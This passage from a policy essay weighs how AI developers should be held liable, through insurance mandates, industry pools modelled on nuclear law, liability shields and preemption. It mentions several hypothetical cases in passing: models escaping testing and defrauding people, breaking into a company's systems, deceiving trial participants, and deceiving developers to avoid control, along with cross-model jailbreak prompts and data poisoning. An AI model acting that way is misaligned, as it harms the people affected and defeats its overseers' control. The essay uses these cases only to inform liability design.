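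A cap normally weakens deterrence, but Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a firm can lose. If legislators set the cap well above the firm's assets and require the firm to insure up to it, the firm pays for more of its risk than it would uninsured. The firm in the earlier example, with $2 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, faces an expected liability of only $2 million a year. With a $10 billion cap and full insurance, a fair premium would be $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the firm $5 million a year in premiums, compared with $1 million in expected liability if it were uninsured.

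Like any compulsory insurance, this scheme depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. It also fails for rich firms, because the cap would cut the expected annual cost to a firm with $50 billion in assets from $20 million to $10 million.

A cap of $200 billion would be high enough for almost any developer, but private insurers could not cover it. Trout later estimated that they could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a companion paper by Trout, proposes that the government cover what insurers cannot, charge developers risk-based fees, and return the money to the industry for safety research. To set those fees, the government would have to price risks that insurers had found too uncertain.

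### Can insurers act as regulators?

Trout tested the idea more thoroughly in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). By then Trout worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but the company did not fund the paper.

Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, safety conditions and risk-based prices outweigh the insured firm's weaker motive to take care. Trout finds this most likely under four conditions:

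- The insurer covers a few large companies for large sums against rare disasters, so it cannot afford to wait and learn from claims.
- It specialises in the industry or, better still, is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own.
- It has little competition, so rivals cannot profit from its safety research.
- Liability is clear and strict. Under a negligence rule, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a client hide its carelessness than to prevent accidents.

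Nuclear power meets most of these conditions, and its insurers have a good record of estimating risk. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. But core damage is much more common than an accident that exhausts the industry's fund, so the insurers' record does not answer Heyes's doubt that any insurer knows the odds of a catastrophe.

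Insurers have a more mixed record in other industries. Cyber insurers stayed profitable through the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost them about $3 billion, partly because their policies excluded or limited many catastrophes. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, coped well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even with little data, but not dangers they have overlooked. AI could well produce dangers that insurers overlook, though Trout doubts that governments or markets would foresee them any better.

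In the paper, Trout also no longer considers insolvency the main reason to insure AI, because companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay $20 billion. Some start-ups could not, although that judgement was based on finances from mid-2025 and the largest start-ups have grown enormously since. Trout now worries more about the race for market share, overconfident founders, safety research that competitors can copy, and the damage one careless developer could do to the industry's reputation.

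Trout therefore recommends requiring only the leading developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, but with perhaps $2 billion of cover or more each. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would do little to restrain the parent. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers did not. A broad requirement with limits of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many small risks.

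### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers were mostly moving away from AI risk. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Its co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, so they know the market well but also have an interest in its growth.

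A few specialists sold separate AI policies that covered problems such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement. The highest limit was $50 million, a tenth of the private insurance a large nuclear site must carry and one fortieth of the $2 billion Trout suggests. Most cover was still "silent", meaning it came from older policies that did not mention AI. Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. Some insurers also excluded large-scale failures of the underlying model. A business could therefore have cover for its own chatbot's mistake but not for a developer's fault that affected thousands of businesses at once.

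Catastrophic cover was harder to find. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for 6–10% of the limit each year, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if anyone sold it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual tests of insurability, including whether losses happen by chance and whether customers can afford the premium. A deliberate attack with a stolen model would fail the first test, and all but the largest developers would struggle to afford a $2 billion policy.

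### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

If insurers will not supply enough cover, AI developers could promise to pay into a pool after a disaster, as reactor owners do. The nuclear pool would raise up to about $15 billion by charging owners as much as $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Six AI developers would each have to pay about $2.5 billion to raise the same amount. At $158 million each, they would raise less than $1 billion. The nuclear rules also spread payments over several years. If the six developers together paid as much each year as all the reactor owners would, each would owe about $390 million a year for more than six years.

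A small pool depends heavily on each member. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other five would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the full amount. In the nuclear pool, losing one reactor's contribution would add less than $2 million to the share owed for each of the others.

One failure could also affect several developers at once. Trout and colleagues describe prompts that defeat the safeguards of many different models, poisoned data that several companies could train on, and flaws in shared software that connects models to other tools. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing infrastructure that AI agents run on. So far, attacks on these shared weaknesses have only been research demonstrations, and fast software updates limit the danger. But even if a disaster involved only one developer, frightened investors might withdraw from all of them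 just as the developers' payments to the pool fell due.

Equal shares also weaken each member's reason to take care. Suppose a precaution would reduce the pool's expected payments by $60 million. The developer that adopted it would save only $10 million. The other five would save the rest, so they would have a reason to insist on the precaution, and a stronger one than a reactor owner who pays one ninety-fifth of the bill. But nuclear history suggests that sharing the bill is not enough to make companies police each other. Trout notes that Congress created the owners' pool in 1975, but owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Owners must belong to the institute to join the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and its inspections affect their premiums. An advance premium that rises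 after a bad inspection seems a better model for AI than a bill after a disaster.

A flat levy would be hard on new entrants. A start-up with $1 billion in assets could not credibly promise $2.5 billion, so it would need a rich backer or have to stay out of the regulated group. If the levy were proportional to computing power instead, a developer with 40% of the group's total would owe $6 billion and one with 1% would owe $150 million.

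Computing power is a rough measure of danger, however. An efficient developer could build a dangerous model with little computing power, while a large one might use most of its computers to answer harmless questions. The rule would also need a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). If crossing such a threshold triggered a levy of billions, developers would stop just below it, so the levy should rise gradually. Legislators would also have to stop established members of a mutual from setting entry conditions that only they could meet.

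### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it breaks

Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with four industries and consider nuclear energy the closest parallel. Both industries have few major companies and little data on disasters, and both could do more damage than a company can pay for. One company's accident can also turn the public against the whole industry. But the differences between nuclear energy and AI matter more than these similarities for the design of a liability rule.

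| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Site and event | A release of radiation from a known plant | Harm may start in a customer's system and spread across borders |
| Proof of causation | Easier for evacuation costs than for cancers years later | Easier if logs record what a model did, harder if many systems contributed |
| Misuse by third parties | The operator guards the plant | Anyone with access may misuse the model |
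| Control after release | The operator keeps the reactor | The developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model |
| Regulator | Licenses and inspects every plant | No US federal licence |

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, classes nuclear accidents as relatively simple risks, even though their effects last for decades. AI can cause simple harms too, but also fast-moving financial crises and slow damage with no single cause. A pool could cover the damage if an AI agent shut down a power grid, because the event has a date, a place and identifiable victims. A pool would be a poor way to compensate people for gradual harm involving dozens of companies' models.

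Nuclear law holds the company that runs the reactor liable for an accident, but Trout would hold the model's developer liable and protect the businesses that use the model. This makes sense when the developer runs the model on its own servers, since it can monitor use and withdraw access. But victims could not sue a customer that ignored safety instructions, so the developer would need a right to recover money from that customer. Trout and colleagues explain that exclusive liability generally allows such a right.

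Open-weight models fit the scheme badly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run it and remove its safeguards. Keeping the developer solely liable would make it insure the conduct of strangers it could not monitor, but exempting it might leave victims with nobody to sue who could pay. The problem is harder when the companies involved are in different countries. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model and gives patients bad information. The local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

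Deliberate misuse is hard to insure even when a model is closed. Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear operator is liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to AI. That would give developers a reason to guard their models, but insurers have trouble pricing or preventing crime. Trout accepts that insurers have this trouble, but still wants compulsory policies to cover harm from biological and chemical weapons, even though a criminal is likely to be involved.

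A pool would also need a public authority to decide which events count and who must join. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes these decisions for reactors and can revoke the licence of an operator that ignores the industry's own inspectors. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices, which would provide part of the public oversight that AI lacks.

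Some AI proposals describe the nuclear system as having a government guarantee that it no longer has. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the system's third layer, after private insurance and the industry's pool. For large reactors, that layer is now only Congress's promise to act. To give AI a real guarantee, legislators would have to set the sum and the source of money in advance, and they could charge developers for it.

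## Should AI developer liability be decided now or later?

Congress could decide AI developers' liability now by granting a shield, imposing a defined duty, or barring preemption so that state courts and legislatures stay free to work out the rules. A bill can also mix these approaches. The Senate draft that Stan describes, for example, would impose a duty of care and override state AI laws.

All four early liability shields lasted, so Congress should expect a shield for AI to last too. There is much less evidence about imposing duties on a young industry. The closest example is India's 2010 rule on nuclear suppliers, which lasted fifteen years. Europe added most of its duties for online platforms after the leading platforms had grown large. The American railway and car industries developed under rules made mostly by judges, though courts took decades to settle what duties carmakers owed.

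Congress can also grant a shield late. It protected aircraft makers eight years after Cessna stopped building piston planes, and suppliers of implant materials eight years after the jaw-implant maker Vitek went bankrupt. By then it could see which lawsuits were driving companies away, so it could write narrow laws. But the delay did harm, since implant patenting had already fallen by more than a third relative to other devices.

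### The main positions

Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks that preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement would repeat the mistake of Section 230. In Senate testimony in March 2026, he called Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning a law that decides who will govern an industry rather than how. He warned that such a law tends to be "the last major law" an industry faces, because the groups it empowers can block later corrections. He would accept preemption if Congress passed a substantive replacement, such as standards that agencies can update, safe harbours for companies that pass independent reviews, and compulsory insurance.

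The comparison fits some preemption proposals better than others. Carson described preemption as stopping states from applying their tort law to AI. The Great American AI Act, published three months later, would probably not have preempted ordinary tort law. But Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the act's key phrase, "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how broadly courts would interpret it.

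Supporters of early protection worry more about lawsuits. In a Cato Institute paper, *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, Inserra (2026) expects many judges to decide that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Even if developers eventually won, they would have to pay for years of litigation. Inserra therefore thinks AI may need extra legal protection, and adds that holding back American companies would not slow their Chinese rivals.

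Matt Perault, a professor, has argued that companies will release language models much less widely if any user's prompt can expose them to a long lawsuit. *Sorry Sydney*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, replies that large companies can afford lawsuits more easily than small ones in other industries too. A national restaurant chain can afford a food-poisoning case more easily than a small café can, but nobody concludes that small cafés should be exempt from liability. Public Knowledge supports Section 230 for websites, but it would apply ordinary tort law to AI now and reconsider if frivolous lawsuits turned out to be holding back clear benefits.

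Dean Ball doubts that tort law suits AI but thinks developers would be unwise to rely on the status quo. Judges built strict product liability largely without legislation, and they could extend it to AI in the same way. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers two compromises. In the first, developers could accept a central regulator in return for a safe harbour or firm limits on liability. In the second, they could accept negligence law with a safe harbour for those that follow industry best practices.

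Ball's more original idea is for AI systems to negotiate a contract for each commercial use. Developers that take part would be shielded from tort claims. A florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. The weakness is that bystanders would have no say in the contract's terms, though it could set aside money for them. Another of Ball's essays, Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, proposes protecting developers from liability for users' misuse but not for the developers' own misconduct. If a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people, its developer would have to pay.

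Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants legislatures to make AI developers strictly liable before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that companies respond to the liability they expect, so a clear statute can make them more careful long before any court awards damages. On this view, if legislatures wait for judges to settle the rule, they lose the years in which it would do the most good.

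AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) takes almost the opposite view, arguing that norms about AI are still forming, judges may lack the technical knowledge to set good precedents, and states may lack the staff to enforce their own laws. But it also calls on Congress to prevent fifty different state regimes. That would itself be an early decision, and it would stop states from finding out which rules work.

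Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single rule will work for every use of AI. They expect negligence to suit some uses, and product liability, strict liability or a special statute to suit others. If they are right, Congress should be wary of adopting one general rule now, whether it favours developers or victims.

### Can courts learn fast enough?

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is confident that courts can adapt tort law to AI, because it adjusted to the internet without having to be replaced. But the internet is an imperfect example. Section 230 took many of the hardest questions away from the courts, so judges had much less adapting to do.

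AI cases have moved at very different speeds. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about fares in November 2022, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in February 2024. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) also describes the first American jury verdict against a carmaker over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The verdict came in August 2025, six years after the crash, and the software in new cars had changed many times by then.

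As AI changes, court rulings on general principles stay useful longer than rulings on technical standards. The rule that a company answers for what its chatbot tells customers applies just as well to the next model, but a ruling on whether a developer ran the right safety tests in 2026 may be of little use in 2030. Settlements further slow the development of precedent. Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, for example, settled before it reached an appeals court.

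Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks negligence is flexible enough to be the main rule, with two additions. Courts would let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also let a jury hear a case without further proof of carelessness when a model does something close to a crime or intentional tort.

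These changes would help the company in the earlier example, which lost $1 million in sales after a model under test broke into its systems. It could seek compensation for the lost sales as well as its repair costs, and it would not have to find out exactly what the developer did wrong. But each state's courts would have to adopt the changes, and Massachusetts took thirty years to follow New York's 1916 ruling on defective cars.

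Ramakrishnan also identifies a problem that better doctrine cannot solve. A developer that investigates a new danger creates documents that a plaintiff can use against it, so liability may discourage the research that society needs from developers. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. The need for these checks is a good reason to create a regulator now, even if Congress leaves damages to the courts.

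Bullock also argues that the federal government should start building capacity before the next emergency, because technical expertise takes years to develop. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, the government was improvising with powers that Congress had designed for other purposes.

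### Is the industry already concentrated?

Congress passed Section 230 before Google or Facebook existed, but frontier AI already has recognisable leaders. Ramakrishnan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and notes that several work closely with cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Together these companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

The argument that a new industry needs protection from ruinous legal bills is therefore weak for the leading developers. It is stronger for start-ups that build products on the leading developers' models or release smaller models of their own. Congress could protect those start-ups without also shielding companies like Google.

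Market concentration also affects who pays for harm. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, warned senators that powerful developers could use contracts to push liability onto smaller customers, who can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. Ball instead expects developers to promise to cover their customers' liability for low-risk uses, as cloud companies often do. Competition between developers would make Ball's prediction more likely, while customers with only one realistic supplier would be more exposed to the contracts Arnold describes. A rule that relies heavily on contracts is therefore safer if it limits how much liability developers can shift to their customers.

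### Could anyone pay for the worst harms?

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, because the developer would go bankrupt or the courts might no longer be working.

Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. In one example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part, and a hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

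That award makes the developer bear the full risk only if a smaller accident always comes first as a warning. If just one in ten such systems caused a smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to rise to $20 billion to make up the difference. Many developers could not pay that either. Weil accepts that the method works badly when warnings are unlikely.

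Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In Weil's example, these damages would be 200 times the actual harm, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, though insurers may not sell enough of it.

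Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent extreme disasters, because managers tend not to think about such risks. Weil is more hopeful about liability but rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would keep an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe, without a liability cap that would shift it to the public.

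Arnold suggests deciding what can wait by how hard a harm is to control or repair. If it is hard, as with the collapse of a financial system, developers should have duties to look for it before release. If a harm is easy to contain, the law can concentrate on quick detection and repair. The case for acting now is therefore strongest for catastrophes, because a rule made after the first one comes too late for its victims. Courts can gradually work out who pays for smaller harms, such as a chatbot misquoting a fare.

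### Could a later Congress correct a mistake?

Carson (2025), in *A New Section 230*, argues that once an industry has grown powerful with little accountability, politicians will lack the resolve to deal with its harms. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, fears that Anthropic's leaked bill could use up the current political opportunity and prevent stronger regulation. Bullock, by contrast, thinks even a poorly run federal programme could be worth having, because a later administration could use its legal powers properly.

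How much this disagreement matters depends on how often legislators or courts reverse a bad rule. Suppose that a mistaken rule costs society $1 billion a year and has the same chance of being reversed each year. It would last 20 years on average if that chance were 5% (1 ÷ 0.05), but only four if it were 25%. Suppose also that Congress has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong rule today, but could halve that chance by studying the problem for two years.

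| | 5% chance of reversal each year | 25% chance of reversal each year |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of a mistaken rule | 20 years | 4 years |
| Chance that it lasts more than ten years | 60% | 6% |
| Total cost of a mistaken rule | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected cost of deciding now | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Expected cost of deciding in two years, before the cost of delay | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |
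| Delay is worthwhile if it costs less than | $2 billion a year | $0.4 billion a year |

Waiting is five times as valuable when the rule is hard to reverse as when it is easy to reverse. Congress can act on weaker evidence in the easy case, because it will probably fix a mistake soon.

A shield may also be harder to reverse than a duty, because its beneficiaries are organised and its victims often are not. If a shield has the 5% chance of reversal and a duty has the 25% chance, a wrong shield costs $20 billion in total and a wrong duty costs $4 billion. Congress should then choose the shield only if it is more than 83% sure that the shield is right, because at 83% the expected cost of a mistake is about $3.3 billion with either choice.

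The 5% figure is roughly in line with the four histories. By 2026 the four shields had been in force for a combined 153 years, and no legislature had abolished any of them. On a generous count, legislators or courts made seven major changes against the shielded companies: the nuclear amendments of 1975 and 1988, FOSTA, the design rulings that began in 2021, Europe's copyright exception, the Digital Services Act and the Court of Justice's recent decisions. That is about one change per shield every 22 years. The true rate for young industries could be higher, because people rarely study shields that disappeared quickly.

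This arithmetic leaves out the permanent harm that even an easily reversed rule can do. Four years of heavy liability could bankrupt start-ups that never return, and a careless developer could cause a catastrophe while Congress is still studying the issue. Legislators should therefore consider how much damage each mistake would do as well as how long the mistake would last.

### Features that keep a rule correctable

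An expiry date helps only if Congress is willing to let the rule lapse. The Great American AI Act's preemption would have ended after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, a three-year provision would last fifteen years on average. Price-Anderson's earlier renewals are some evidence in favor of expiry dates, but its current forty-year term largely defeats their purpose.

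If AI preemption expired, states could enforce their own laws again. Developers would dislike that, but like the owners of existing reactors, they would not lose all protection at once. Such a modest penalty for missing the deadline makes it more believable that Congress would let the rule end.

Conditional liability shields have a better record than unconditional ones. The DMCA and the EU's hosting exemption left victims a remedy against hosts that ignored valid complaints, and courts could adjust what a host had to know before it lost protection as the technology changed. But the DMCA's condition about standard technical measures had no effect because there was no agreed standard. A safe harbour for AI developers that follow industry best practices could fail in the same way unless an agency can set the standard when the industry does not.

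Independent audits are another possible condition. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the AI governance group Fathom favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Bullock warns that auditors chosen and paid by developers will compete to be the least troublesome, and wants the government to license them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

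Size thresholds can limit the harm from a mistake by exempting small companies, but they need updating, as Price-Anderson's 100-megawatt line shows. The Great American AI Act used revenue thresholds, covering frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum, and applying its main safety requirements from $500 million, according to Roll Call. Revenue is easy to measure, but a new company can train a dangerous model before it earns anything. The EU's thresholds for platforms are too recent to show whether they help challengers.

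Savings clauses, which state that a federal law leaves other law in force, are among the best-supported options. Section 230's exception for federal criminal law let the government seize Backpage without a new statute. But Section 230 also blocked inconsistent state law, so states could not test holding platforms liable for content they had been notified about. In Europe, the prospect of more national laws like Germany's helped persuade the EU to act.

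Leaving states free to set their own rules has the drawback of creating a patchwork, which would be hardest on small developers, according to AI Frontiers. Carson objected that the Great American AI Act would turn the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. Congress could instead override state laws only on subjects that the federal law covers. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, one version of that bill would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states in charge of how people use AI.

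None of the four shields relied on incident reporting, so their histories cannot show how well it works. They do show that problems are hard to measure when information is poor. Researchers could study mistaken copyright notices at scale only because some recipients, chiefly Google, voluntarily sent theirs to a public archive. Reports of near misses involving AI would be especially valuable to regulators and to a scheme like Weil's. Future of Privacy Forum says that the Great American AI Act's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike state laws, did not require actual harm. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid control, which could be among the most useful warnings.

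Scheduled review has the weakest record. For two decades, the EU's two-yearly reports did not lead to a general replacement of its liability rules, and Congress did not follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advice to extend the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years. A review is more likely to lead to change if an agency can act on it. Arnold and Carson would both let agencies update developers' duties without a new statute, though a future administration could use the same power to weaken those duties.
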